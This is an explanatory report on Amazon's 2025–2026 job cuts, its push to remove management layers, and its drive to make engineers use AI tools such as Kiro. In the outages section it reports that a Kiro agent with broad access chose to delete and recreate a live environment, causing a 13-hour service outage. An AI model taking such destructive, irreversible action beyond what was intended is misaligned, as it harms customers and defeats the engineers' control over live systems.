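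The cuts came in the middle of re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas, where Amazon expected about 60,000 people, and headlines emphasized the timing. Reporters did not name AWS among the affected units, so the conference and the layoffs mostly concerned different parts of the company.

### Why the total is uncertain

The smaller cuts with published figures add about 1,000 to 2,600 jobs to the 30,000. The low estimate counts 95 jobs for October 2026, assuming that all the jobs in the November filing belong to that round, and 300 for December, the number reported in Stores. The high estimate counts 999 for each. Both include 84, 57 and 121 jobs from the other filings, 250 in devices and 100 in robotics. Neither includes the Selling Partner Services and AGI cuts, or any robotics jobs beyond the first 100. Even if these added several hundred jobs, the two large rounds would still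 account for about nine tenths of all the jobs cut.

The large rounds are therefore the main source of uncertainty. Both of Amazon's figures are approximate. If it rounded each to the nearest thousand, their sum could be off by up to 1,000 in either direction, as much as the upper limit for the whole October 2026 round. The figures also measure different things, since October 2025's was an overall reduction after hiring and January 2026's was the number of roles affected. Their sum gives a reasonable idea of scale, but it is neither the number of people dismissed nor the fall in the workforce.

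Fewer people left Amazon than the number of jobs it cut, because some moved to other roles inside the company. Amazon has not published how many did. If one in ten of those affected by the two large rounds had moved, 3,000 fewer people would have left, which is more than all the smaller cuts with known figures combined. Galetti also wrote in both messages that Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic, so layoffs alone do not show how much the office workforce shrank.

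Layoff filings reveal job cuts only after a delay, and only in some places. The employees covered by the 57-job filing had known since May or early June, before the public did. For the December 2026 round, if Amazon keeps the affected employees on its payroll for 90 days, until 1 March 2027, a Washington filing with 60 days' notice would not be due until 31 December. It would be required only if enough jobs were cut in the state.

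### Many small rounds compared with a few large ones

In January Galetti told staff that making broad reductions every few months was "not our plan", but that every team would continue to make adjustments. Amazon has announced no company-wide round since, but known cuts have come no more than about ten weeks apart.

The small rounds attract less attention and are less well documented. For the two large rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026, Amazon published the number of job cuts and outlined the support on offer. It confirmed the robotics, Selling Partner Services, AGI, Stores and December cuts without giving a number for any of them. The Washington filings list 4,501 layoffs for the two large rounds and 357 jobs in the four smaller filings.

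The small rounds have put the average employee at much less risk than the two large ones, which removed about one corporate job in 12. Even at the top of the range above, the smaller cuts since January come to about one in 125 of the roughly 320,000 jobs that would remain without new hiring. Some teams have been cut repeatedly, though, and devices staff have had more reason to worry than these averages suggest. They lost jobs in both large rounds and again in October 2026, and the December round reached the Kindle business.

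A single cut of 2,500 jobs in March, with a believable promise of no more until 2027, would have eliminated as many jobs without leaving the remaining employees to wonder whether they were next. But managers would have needed to know in March which jobs they would want to cut in December. Jassy gave a similar reason in March 2023 for not announcing the 9,000 cuts together with the earlier 18,000. He said some teams had not finished their reviews, and he preferred to share decisions as they were made.

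Announcing job cuts early prolongs the uncertainty for employees. Jassy announced the 9,000 job cuts before teams had decided which jobs to eliminate, and he aimed to have the decisions complete by mid to late April. Employees in AWS, advertising, human resources and the streaming service Twitch therefore waited weeks to learn whether they would lose their jobs. In the smaller AWS cut of July 2025, several people learned by email on a Thursday morning that they had lost their jobs and that Amazon was deactivating their computers. The shorter notice spared them some of the worry but left them less time to prepare.

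In spring 2026, anonymous posts on Blind, a forum for employees, predicted 14,000 more cuts in May. An Amazon spokesperson called the reports "false and not based in fact", according to Sharma. No cut of that size came, but the Selling Partner Services layoffs did happen in May.

The American Bazaar (2026) collected Reddit posts from people who said they had lost jobs at Amazon that spring. One described being laid off in April with several teammates and wondered whether the company was now cutting "in small batches" instead of one large round. If this account is accurate, the table omits at least one cut. Another, a programme manager with almost two years at Amazon, was relieved to go because the stress no longer seemed worth it. The posts are anonymous and their writers chose to come forward, so they don't show how common these reactions were.

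A third writer, with more than nine years' service, said severance was one week's pay for every six months worked, up to 20 weeks, plus six months of insurance premiums. By that formula, nine years would earn 18 weeks' pay, which fits the writer's remark about being close to the cap. The programme manager would get about three weeks' pay. Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that staff in the July AGI round also received 90 days of pay and benefits and remained eligible for severance. Staff cut in small rounds do not seem to have received worse packages.

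## Removing layers of management

Galetti told staff that Amazon made both large rounds of cuts because it wanted fewer layers of management. In a January 2026 message to staff, which Amazon published, she described the work as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". Amazon's push to remove management layers, a practice called delayering, began in September 2024, 13 months before the first of those rounds.

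### The 15% target and the mailbox

In a message to all staff, which Amazon also published, Jassy asked the organisation under each top executive to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. Individual contributors are employees who manage nobody.

Jassy wrote that years of fast hiring had added many managers and more layers of management. Staff held "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings", more managers expected to check each proposal before it could advance, and people in charge of projects hesitated to make recommendations because someone else would decide. He argued that most of Amazon's decisions are "two-way doors", meaning the company can reverse them, so they need less checking.

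In the same message, Jassy asked employees to send examples of needless process to a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" that he promised to read himself. By April 2025, he had received almost 1,000 replies and Amazon had made more than 375 changes, according to *Andy Jassy asked Amazon employees to call out all the red tape* (Nolan, 2025). The count doesn't show how much time the changes saved, since dropping one form and abolishing a whole approval step would each be counted as one change.

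Jassy told Bloomberg that Amazon had reached the ratio target early, Fortune (2025) reported at the start of March. Later that month, the company described those affected as a "relatively small subset of employees", according to Slashdot's *Amazon CEO Criticizes Manager Fiefdoms and Stresses the Need For 'Meritocracy'*. In May, HR Grapevine (2025) quoted Jassy as wanting to flatten the company further. Amazon has not published the ratio from before or after it removed the layers, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the target.

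Amazon last gave removing layers of management as a reason for job cuts in its January 2026 message. Explaining the AGI cut in July, a spokesperson mentioned speed ("so we can move faster on what counts") but not layers (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In explaining the October and December 2026 cuts, Amazon mentioned a better "structure", which may or may not mean fewer layers.

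### What a higher ratio does to managers and levels

A business with 1,000 individual contributors and 100 managers has 10 contributors per manager. A 15% increase raises that ratio to 11.5. If the number of contributors stays the same, the business can keep about 87 managers (1,000 divided by 11.5) and must cut about 13.

The remaining managers take on more people. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them, including lower-ranking managers. Everyone except the person at the top reports to somebody, so the average span in this business is 1,099 divided by 100, or about 11. With 87 managers, it rises to 1,086 divided by 87, or about 12.5, so each manager gains one or two people on average.

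An organisation can cut managers without removing levels, although Jassy wrote in his message as if fewer managers would mean fewer levels. In a larger organisation with 10,000 individual contributors and six direct reports per manager, the contributors need about 1,667 managers, who need about 278 managers of their own, and so on up to one person at the top.

| | Span of 6 | Span of 6.75 | Span of 10 |
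|---|---|---|---|
| First-level managers | 1,667 | 1,481 | 1,000 |
| Second level | 278 | 219 | 100 |
| Third level | 46 | 33 | 10 |
| Fourth level | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Fifth level | 1 | 1 | none |
| All managers | 2,000 | 1,739 | 1,111 |
| Individual contributors per manager | 5 | 5.75 | 9 |

(The spans near the top are approximate, because the numbers of managers have to be whole.)

The middle column shows Jassy's 15% increase in the ratio, which removes 261 managers but no levels. To go from five levels to four by widening every span equally, this organisation would have to raise the ratio by 80%, from 5 to 9.

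Real organisations are less regular, which makes levels easier to remove. A director might have only two senior managers, each with three managers. If both senior managers go, the director has a manageable six direct reports, and everyone below is one step closer to the top. But an organisation could also meet the 15% target by merging small teams at the bottom, which leaves the chain of approval above them as long as before. Amazon's target was based on the number of managers, whereas Jassy's complaint about pre-meetings was mostly about the length of the chain.

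### How to reach the target without layoffs

Dismissing managers is only one way to raise the ratio. For the business with 1,000 individual contributors and 100 managers, these all work:

| Method | Individual contributors afterwards | Managers afterwards | Jobs in the layoff count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss 13 managers | 1,000 | 87 | 13 |
| Turn 12 managers into individual contributors | 1,012 | 88 | 0 |
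| Leave 13 posts empty as managers resign | 1,000 | 87 | 0 |
| Hire 150 people, none of them managers | 1,150 | 100 | 0 |

Reaching the target by turning managers into individual contributors takes one fewer manager than dismissing them, because each change both reduces the number of managers and adds an individual contributor. Reaching it by hiring alone would require the workforce to grow by nearly 14% in about six months, so hiring can hardly have been more than a partial contribution at Amazon. Resignations may also have helped. Amazon's September 2024 message also announced that staff had to return to the office five days a week from January 2025, and some managers may have left because of it, but Amazon has given no figures.

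When two teams of five merge into one team of ten, one of the two managers has to leave, take a vacant post elsewhere or stop managing. The layoff count would include that manager only if they were dismissed.

Amazon relied mainly on methods that don't appear in the layoff count. It combined teams and moved some managers down a level, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the 'Way to Get Ahead' at Amazon* (Shibu, 2025), which also quotes the company as having "a number of ways" to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers "without eliminating roles". But a senior manager who moves down a level may still be a manager, in which case the ratio changes only if somebody further down stops managing. A manager with a single direct report could also hand that person to a colleague, keep doing much the same work and count as an individual contributor. Some of the 15% increase in the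 ratio could be reclassification, with little effect on how Amazon makes decisions.

These methods also save little money. A former manager who stays at Amazon still draws a salary, while a dismissed one does not.

### The forecast of 14,000 manager jobs

In October 2024, Morgan Stanley analysts forecast that the target could eliminate 13,834 manager jobs, which NBC Boston rounded up to "as many as 14,000". Business Insider reported that the analysts assumed 7% of Amazon's whole workforce were managers. That gave 105,770 managers in mid-2024, which would fall to 91,936 after the change. The second number is almost exactly the first divided by 1.15, so the forecast attributes the whole increase to cuts in managers and none of it to the other methods.

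The 7% figure is also questionable. If all 105,770 managers had been among the roughly 350,000 corporate employees, Amazon would have had little more than two individual contributors for each manager. Either the estimate includes many warehouse managers or it is too high.

Morgan Stanley estimated the saving at $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion, assuming each manager costs $200,000 to $350,000 a year, according to Entrepreneur. At those rates, 13,834 managers would cost $2.8 billion to $4.8 billion a year. The published range is three quarters of that, possibly because the analysts counted only the nine months of 2025 left after the deadline.

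The forecast had some basis when they made it, because Business Insider had reported an internal Amazon document that said the change could eliminate roles. But by the deadline Amazon had made only a small round of layoffs, in January 2025, which Shibu says affected dozens of people in communications and sustainability.

Amazon then cut about 14,000 jobs in October 2025. The match with Morgan Stanley's earlier forecast is a coincidence, since the forecast covered only managers and Amazon's number covered corporate jobs of every kind, including hundreds of engineers.

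### Research on flatter companies

American companies were removing layers of management long before Amazon was. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at about 300 large US companies between 1986 and 1999. They found more managers reporting directly to the chief executive and fewer levels between the chief executive and the heads of business units. NBER's *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary of their work, adds that pay rose more steeply from one rank to the next as companies flattened. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, managers in flatter companies earned less at lower levels and more at higher levels than those in companies with more layers.

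Competition seems to be one reason companies flatten. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used data on large US companies from the same years and found that companies cut positions between the chief executive and the division managers after trade liberalisation exposed them to more foreign competition. Because the trade policy came from outside the companies, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of flat and tall firms. It doesn't show whether companies do better after flattening.

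These findings also don't show who gains power when a layer is removed. The organisation chart looks the same whether that layer's decisions pass down to the people doing the work, as Jassy intends, or up to an executive who now has more direct reports.

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) has by far the largest sample, with 3,128 listed US companies from 2016 to 2023. No public record shows who reports to whom, so Ewens and Giroud inferred the layers from the online CVs of about seven million employees. If people in one job regularly move on to another and seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. Jobs that people move between in both directions probably belong to the same layer. The average company had between nine and ten layers by this method.

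The researchers then compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year. Companies with more layers had higher profits relative to their assets and sales, but also higher overheads and wages, and lower revenue per employee. They promoted more people from within, and their staff stayed longer. They also obtained more patents, and other inventors cited these about as often as flatter companies' patents, so the extra layers did not obviously stifle invention.

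This finding gives reason to doubt that layers are simply waste, but it does not show that Amazon will lose by removing them. The results are correlations, as Ewens and Giroud stress, and profitable companies may just be able to afford more managers. Only 18% of the companies changed their number of layers during the period, and three quarters of the changes were additions, so the study has few examples of companies removing layers, as Amazon is doing. The study also defines layers by job rank, so a junior and a senior engineer who both manage nobody can be in different layers, and dismissing their manager would not change that.

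Economic theory gives a better idea of when removing a layer of management should work. In one group of models that Ewens and Giroud review, employees handle common problems themselves and pass rare ones up to a manager. The company benefits from the manager's knowledge, but it pays someone who produces nothing directly, and it loses time whenever a problem is passed up. Removing the manager makes sense if few problems need passing up, or if the employees below can learn to solve them. Otherwise the problems wait longer for the remaining managers.

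The same theory predicts fewer layers when technology makes knowledge easier to acquire. Ewens and Giroud found that companies lost layers as they advertised for more AI specialists, but the result is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Fortune (2025) noted that generative AI is good at producing the summaries and status reports that take up middle managers' days, but said it was unclear whether this had caused Amazon's October 2025 layoffs.

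### Faster decisions or overloaded managers

A proposal that needs approval from the top goes through four managers in the five-level organisation in the table, and three in a four-level one. If each manager takes three days to read it and ask for changes, the shorter chain saves three days. It may save more if managers hold preparatory meetings before each step, and the proposal is likely to change less along the way. However, none of the studies above measured how fast companies make decisions, so there is less evidence here for faster decisions, the benefit Amazon emphasises most, than for the other benefits.

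Jassy also argues that if managers win promotion by running larger teams, they have a reason to hire people they don't need. At a staff meeting in March 2025 he said there was "no award for having a big team", and that some of the most successful AWS products began with about a dozen people. A higher ratio of employees to managers does not by itself remove that incentive, and could strengthen it, since each remaining manager has a larger team. Removing it would also require different rules for promotion.

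The main drawback is that managers have less time for each person. Shibu cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, not specific to Amazon, in which managers spent nearly 40% of their time on administrative tasks and more than a third felt unprepared to manage people. In a 40-hour week, that much administrative work leaves about 24 hours. If a manager spent all 24 on direct reports, 11 people would get about 2 hours 11 minutes each, and 12.5 people about 1 hour 55 minutes. Losing 16 minutes a week is tolerable, but going from six people to ten would cut each person's time from four hours to less than two and a half. Coaching is also easier to postpone than work with a deadline.

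Removing managers also reduces the chances of promotion. If a tenth of manager posts fall vacant each year, the business with 100 managers has ten openings a year for its 1,000 individual contributors. With 87 managers, it has eight or nine. Openings are even scarcer during the transition, because a business that shrinks by leaving posts empty must leave more than a year's vacancies unfilled to lose 13 managers. Amazon has senior jobs that involve no management, such as principal engineer, but employees who want to lead people still have fewer openings.

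### How much of the layoffs delayering can explain

If Amazon had cut managers and individual contributors in proportion, the ratio between them would have stayed the same, so only the managers it cut beyond their proportional share count as delayering. The ratio in Amazon's offices is unknown, so the table below uses the ratios of 5 and 9 from the earlier example. It starts from 350,000 corporate employees, removes 30,000 and leaves out hiring and changes of role.

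| Individual contributors per manager before the cuts | Managers among the 30,000 if the ratio stays the same | Managers among the 30,000 if the ratio rises by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 (17%) | about 10,900 (36%) |
| 9 | 3,000 (10%) | about 6,800 (23%) |

So even if the two large rounds had raised the ratio by a further 15%, the extra managers would number 3,800 to 5,900, or an eighth to a fifth of the jobs cut.

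State filings list job titles, which allow a rough check of how many managers were cut. Of the 2,303 people in the Washington filing of October 2025, more than 600 were software development engineers, according to GeekWire. Asianet Newsable counts about 500 managers, or 22%, but it is a weak source, and the figure is almost certainly too high for people who managed others. Product managers and program managers often manage a product or a schedule and have no staff. Particle.news' *State Filings Show Engineers Took the Biggest Hit in Amazon's October Layoffs* reports more than 500 of them among some 4,700 job cuts in Washington and three other states. If only half of the 500 managers in Washington had direct reports, managers would make up 11% of the cut there. A proportional share would be 17% if Amazon had five individual contributors per manager, or 10% if it had nine.

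The January 2026 filing points more towards the removal of management layers. GeekWire found a significant number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams among the 2,198 jobs, and took this as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* also lists several directors. But software developers were again the largest group, with hundreds of cuts across three grades, and neither outlet gives a total for people managers.

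A broader definition of bureaucracy would cover more of the jobs. Program managers are not a layer of management, but they coordinate other people's work, and a company could reasonably cut them to reduce meetings. Closing a whole project also removes its manager and engineers together. The dismissal of hundreds of junior and mid-level developers is much harder to explain this way. Jassy wanted to give these employees more ownership, and each one who leaves lowers the ratio of individual contributors to managers that he set out to raise.

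Amazon also met its first target almost entirely without layoffs. It may have run out of easy changes by March 2025 and needed dismissals to remove more layers. Even if so, removing layers would explain the loss of managers but not most of the 30,000 job cuts.

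## How Amazon pushes its staff to use AI

Removing layers of management cannot explain why software developers were the largest group in the Washington filings. Amazon has pushed developers hard to use AI, aiming for more than 80% of them to use AI tools every week, according to the Miami Herald. If the tools let smaller teams do the same work, they may explain some of the cuts. High usage alone doesn't show that smaller teams can do the same work, because people can use a tool often without getting more done.

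### From a request to a release

Amazon's main programming tool is Kiro, which it released in July 2025 and also sells to other companies. Kiro is an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps, such as reading files, changing them and running tests, instead of only answering questions. Employees have also used Q, an assistant that answers questions and helps with code, and MeshClaw, an internal platform for agents that do some of a person's routine work.

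Suppose a team in Stores wants to let shoppers correct a delivery address after placing an order. An engineer describes the feature to Kiro, which drafts a list of requirements, such as removing the option once the parcel has left the warehouse. The engineer corrects the list, perhaps adding a missing rule that the sales tax changes if the new address is in another state. Kiro then proposes a design that lists the systems to change. If the engineer doesn't know how one of them works, a chat assistant can search the company's internal documentation.

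Once the engineer approves the design, Kiro splits it into small tasks, writes the code and the tests, and runs the tests. A colleague reviews the result. The team then installs the new version on a few servers first and watches for errors, in case it has to restore the old version. AI can help at each of these stages, but people decide what the feature should do and how much access the agent gets. Letting an agent change live systems directly saves the engineer time but removes a check.

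In November 2025 Amazon told engineers that it would keep supporting the outside AI coding tools they already used but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Reuters took this to rule out popular rivals such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The restriction covered tools, not the models inside them, since Amazon's own tool, Kiro, launched with Anthropic's Claude models.

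In the same memo, Amazon told engineers that it uses their feedback to improve its products. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to want its engineers to test the tool through heavy use, whether or not it saves labour.

### Targets, dashboards and a leaderboard

Amazon uses an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees use AI, The Information reported in February 2026. Managers can see which tools their staff use and how often they use Kiro. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, which relays that report, adds that Amazon considers AI use in personnel evaluations, including promotions.

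An internal document told teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets", according to People Matters, which cited Business Insider's reporting. The document distinguished between having access to a tool and using it, and included a measure of how likely employees were to recommend the tools. It also cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Some employees had objected to top-down instructions.

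A leaderboard called KiroRank ranked employees by their AI activity, which Amazon's dashboards counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some employees were giving AI trivial jobs to raise their totals. This practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", is an example of Goodhart's law. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* identifies MeshClaw as the platform they used.

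The table shows how little the two measures have to do with useful work. The cases are invented and the token counts are rough.

| What an engineer does in one week | Counts towards the 80% target | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a chat assistant one idle question | yes | 200 | none |
| Has an agent summarise the same 75,000-word manual every working hour | yes | 4 million | none |
| Uses AI to find and fix a fault in the checkout page | yes | 20,000 | fault fixed |
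| Fixes a similar fault without AI | no | 0 | fault fixed |

The second engineer would rank 200 times higher than the third. A team in which everybody copied the first would report 100% adoption.

Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon's assurance seems to conflict with The Information's February report, unless the company considered how regularly people used AI but not how many tokens they used. Employees could hardly have known exactly what Amazon counted, so their suspicion was reasonable.

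Amazon shut KiroRank down in May. A spokesperson called it an informal tracker created by a group of employees and said it was never meant to encourage AI use for its own sake. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail business's core software, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the leaderboard culture did not sound healthy, but that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. An engineer who has written code by hand for ten years may need a push to find out what an agent can do. A weekly-use target provides that push at first, but it mostly measures compliance once nearly everyone has tried the tools.

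On 27 October, less than three weeks after confirming the Stores cut, Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026), an engineering executive in Stores, described token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes as "deeply flawed" measures. Terkowitz wrote that it was best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, and that tokenmaxxing conflicted with frugality, one of Amazon's principles. Terkowitz described a lack of benefit from AI as "a finding, not a failing", and wrote that engineers whose work does not benefit should document why and tell a manager.

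Terkowitz kept the measures, however. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the memo encourages managers to compare employees at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use and find out why the first group uses AI so little and whether the second group's output has risen to match. Terkowitz also thought it appropriate for engineers to use these figures, with care, when thinking about their careers. Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that an engineer who honestly reports that AI didn't help may end up in the group that managers are watching.

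A percentile comparison also continues to put pressure on staff however much they use AI, whereas a fixed target stops doing so once everyone meets it. Even if every member of a team of ten used AI all day, one of them would rank last and could move up only by pushing a colleague into last place. The question about output is a better safeguard against tokenmaxxing, provided managers can tell useful output from a large volume of code.

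### Time saved, code written and products delivered

In August 2024 Jassy wrote that an AI assistant had cut the typical time needed to upgrade an application to a newer version of the programming language Java from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He estimated the total saving at 4,500 developer-years, which equals 22,500 upgrades at 50 days each, assuming 250 working days a year.

The estimate assumes that developers would otherwise have done all the upgrades by hand. Companies often put such work off for years, so the 4,500 years include some work that Amazon would never have paid for. The upgrades still had value, but they did not free 4,500 people for other work or make their jobs unnecessary.

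In December 2025 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, described a project that Amazon had expected to take 30 developers 18 months. Six people using Kiro finished it in 76 days, which is about 15 person-months of work instead of the expected 540. However, the 18-month forecast was never tested, and the six included some of the company's best engineers. Executives also choose which projects to talk about at conferences, so this one may not be typical.

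In a more recent example, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Velocity Labs, a team inside AWS, took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. This example is more informative than a count of tokens or lines of code because the result was a released product. But a small team starting something new avoids much of the checking that a change to Amazon's checkout page needs.

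Terkowitz said more broadly that AI use and code activity "correlate well with the outputs that matter". The memo attributes part of this to higher productivity on the teams that have embraced AI most. But productive engineers may take up new tools sooner, or teams with modern, well-documented software may find AI easier to use. To separate these explanations, Amazon would have to give the tools to some teams at random and withhold them from others, and it has published no such experiment.

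*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer gave randomly selected developers early access to an AI tool that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the tool. The researchers counted a task as complete when a developer submitted a set of changes for colleagues to review, whether or not those changes ended up in a working product.

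A smaller trial in early 2025 gave the opposite result. The research organisation METR asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask employees how much time AI saves them. In February 2026 METR reported that newer tools probably did speed developers up, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers didn't want to work without AI.

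Both trials used tools much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to how fast Amazon's engineers now produce code. How much sooner that code reaches customers also depends on the other stages. Suppose the change to the delivery address takes ten days: two to agree the requirements, one for the design, three to write and test the code, two for review and two for release. If Kiro cuts writing and testing to half a day, that stage becomes six times faster, but the whole job still takes seven and a half days.

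The saving shrinks further if reviewers can't keep up, so a team can write far more code but deliver only slightly more. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, compared more than 1,200 teams in 2025. Those that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more sets of changes, but their reviews took 91% longer. If the review in the example went from two days to four, the job would take nine and a half days, hardly less than before. Faros's figures are correlations, so they don't prove that AI use caused the longer reviews. AI can also help with reviews, so the limit isn't fixed.

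ActivTrak, which makes software for monitoring office work, found something similar outside programming. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in ActivTrak's data on 164,000 workers, time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after people adopted AI tools, while uninterrupted work fell by 9%. AI may not have caused these changes, since people who adopt it may differ from those who don't, or may adopt it when their workload is already growing.

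### The service interruptions of December 2025 and March 2026

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in parts of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer for 13 hours. Customers use the tool to track their cloud spending. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

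Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically access controls that someone had set up wrongly. It said the same error could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Afterwards it required a second person to review access to live systems, among other safeguards.

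The two accounts are compatible. Amazon did not deny in this statement that Kiro made the change, and an agent can do this kind of damage only if someone has given it too much access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have. Loose permissions are also more dangerous when an agent works quickly and without supervision. Amazon's new rule is a sensible response on either account.

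The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving AI coding tools. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The failures in March 2026 were far more visible. Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours on 5 March, and customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. The outage was one of four serious incidents on the retail site in one week, and Amazon attributed it to a faulty software release.

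Treadwell asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the failures. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the later one no longer included the reference to AI.

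Amazon responded that the newspaper had got important points wrong and had corrected some of them. The company said that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon describes the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI", although the engineer was acting on an AI tool's answer. An engineer could have misread the old wiki without help, but might have noticed the page's age, which an assistant hides when it presents outdated instructions as a direct answer. Amazon's reply also covers only about one week of incidents, whereas the briefing note described a trend that went back to the third quarter of 2025. The note may have been wrong about that trend, but Amazon has not published a count of incidents that would show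 the error.

The job cuts may also have contributed. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes this. A team that loses the people who know its older systems is more likely to rely on an AI assistant and less likely to recognise bad advice, so both explanations could be partly true.

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for any AI-assisted change. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this. Amazon later said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false.

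Internal documents nevertheless describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset was meant to add "controlled friction", or deliberate extra steps before a change goes live. Amazon probably tightened the rules for critical systems, regardless of how engineers had written the code, rather than adopting a general rule for AI-assisted work. The extra steps would have used up some of the time that AI saved in writing code for those systems.

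### The employees' open letter

In late November 2025, a month after Amazon announced the first 14,000 job cuts, more than 1,000 of its workers published an open letter to Jassy and other senior executives. The group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice hosts the letter, and the number of signers later reached 1,235. The signers gave job titles but not names, and the group says it verifies them. Many are software engineers, including some in Stores, and others are warehouse staff, Whole Foods cashiers and drivers for delivery contractors.

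They wrote that Amazon was making them use AI while preparing for a future in which "it's easier to discard us". They said managers expected more output in less time and told teams to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, while the company invested little in career advancement. They also objected to the effect of data centres on Amazon's climate goals and to the use of its technology for surveillance and deportation.

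The demand most relevant to the job cuts was for working groups of non-managers with a say in whether and how each part of the company used AI, and in how it carried out AI-related layoffs or hiring freezes. Such groups could have told executives early that a leaderboard was producing pointless work. They would also have taken some control over staffing away from managers, so it is unsurprising that Amazon has not announced any.

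Amazon's answer dealt mainly with the climate. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that spokesperson Brad Glasser called the claim that the company had abandoned its commitments "categorically false" and cited its investments in nuclear and renewable energy. On job cuts, Glasser referred to Galetti's October message to staff. Neither reply addressed the complaint about compulsory AI use.

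About eight in every 10,000 Amazon employees signed the letter, and people with grievances are more likely to sign, so it can't show how common these views were. But other evidence supports the complaint about pressure. In May 2025, Amazon engineers told The New York Times that managers had raised expectations and shortened deadlines. According to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, some teams had shrunk by half but still had to deliver as much code, and a website feature that once took weeks might have to be ready in days. The Financial Times found similar pressure a year later.

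Those accounts don't establish whether AI made half the team unnecessary or Amazon shrank the team to save money and left the remaining engineers to use AI to keep up. In the second case, the engineers would use AI heavily even though AI had not caused the job cut.

### AI in the functions that Amazon cut in October

The October job cuts affected teams in customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering. Amazon uses AI systems in all three areas, but there is much better public evidence of what those systems can do than of how much human work they have replaced.

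| Function | What Amazon says its AI systems do | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | answer customers in a chatbot rebuilt with generative AI | the share of cases that end without a person's help |
| Seller support | draft product listings, answer questions, flag stock and account problems, and act on them with the seller's permission | the number of support cases this prevents |
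| Retail engineering | write and test code, and find information about internal systems | the number of engineers a team needs with and without AI |

The main public source on Amazon's use of AI in customer service is Jassy's June 2025 memo to staff, which mentions the rebuilt chatbot. Simple requests, such as finding a parcel or starting a return, are the easiest to automate. A chatbot could therefore handle a large share of cases without replacing an equal share of jobs.

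Suppose that of every 100 cases, 30 are simple and take an employee four minutes each, while the other 70 take ten minutes each. If the chatbot handles all the simple ones, it deals with 30% of the cases but saves only 120 of the 820 minutes, or about 15% of the work. The saving would be larger if the chatbot also shortened the difficult cases, for example by summarising a customer's history for the employee who takes over. It would be smaller if customers came back because the chatbot had misunderstood them.

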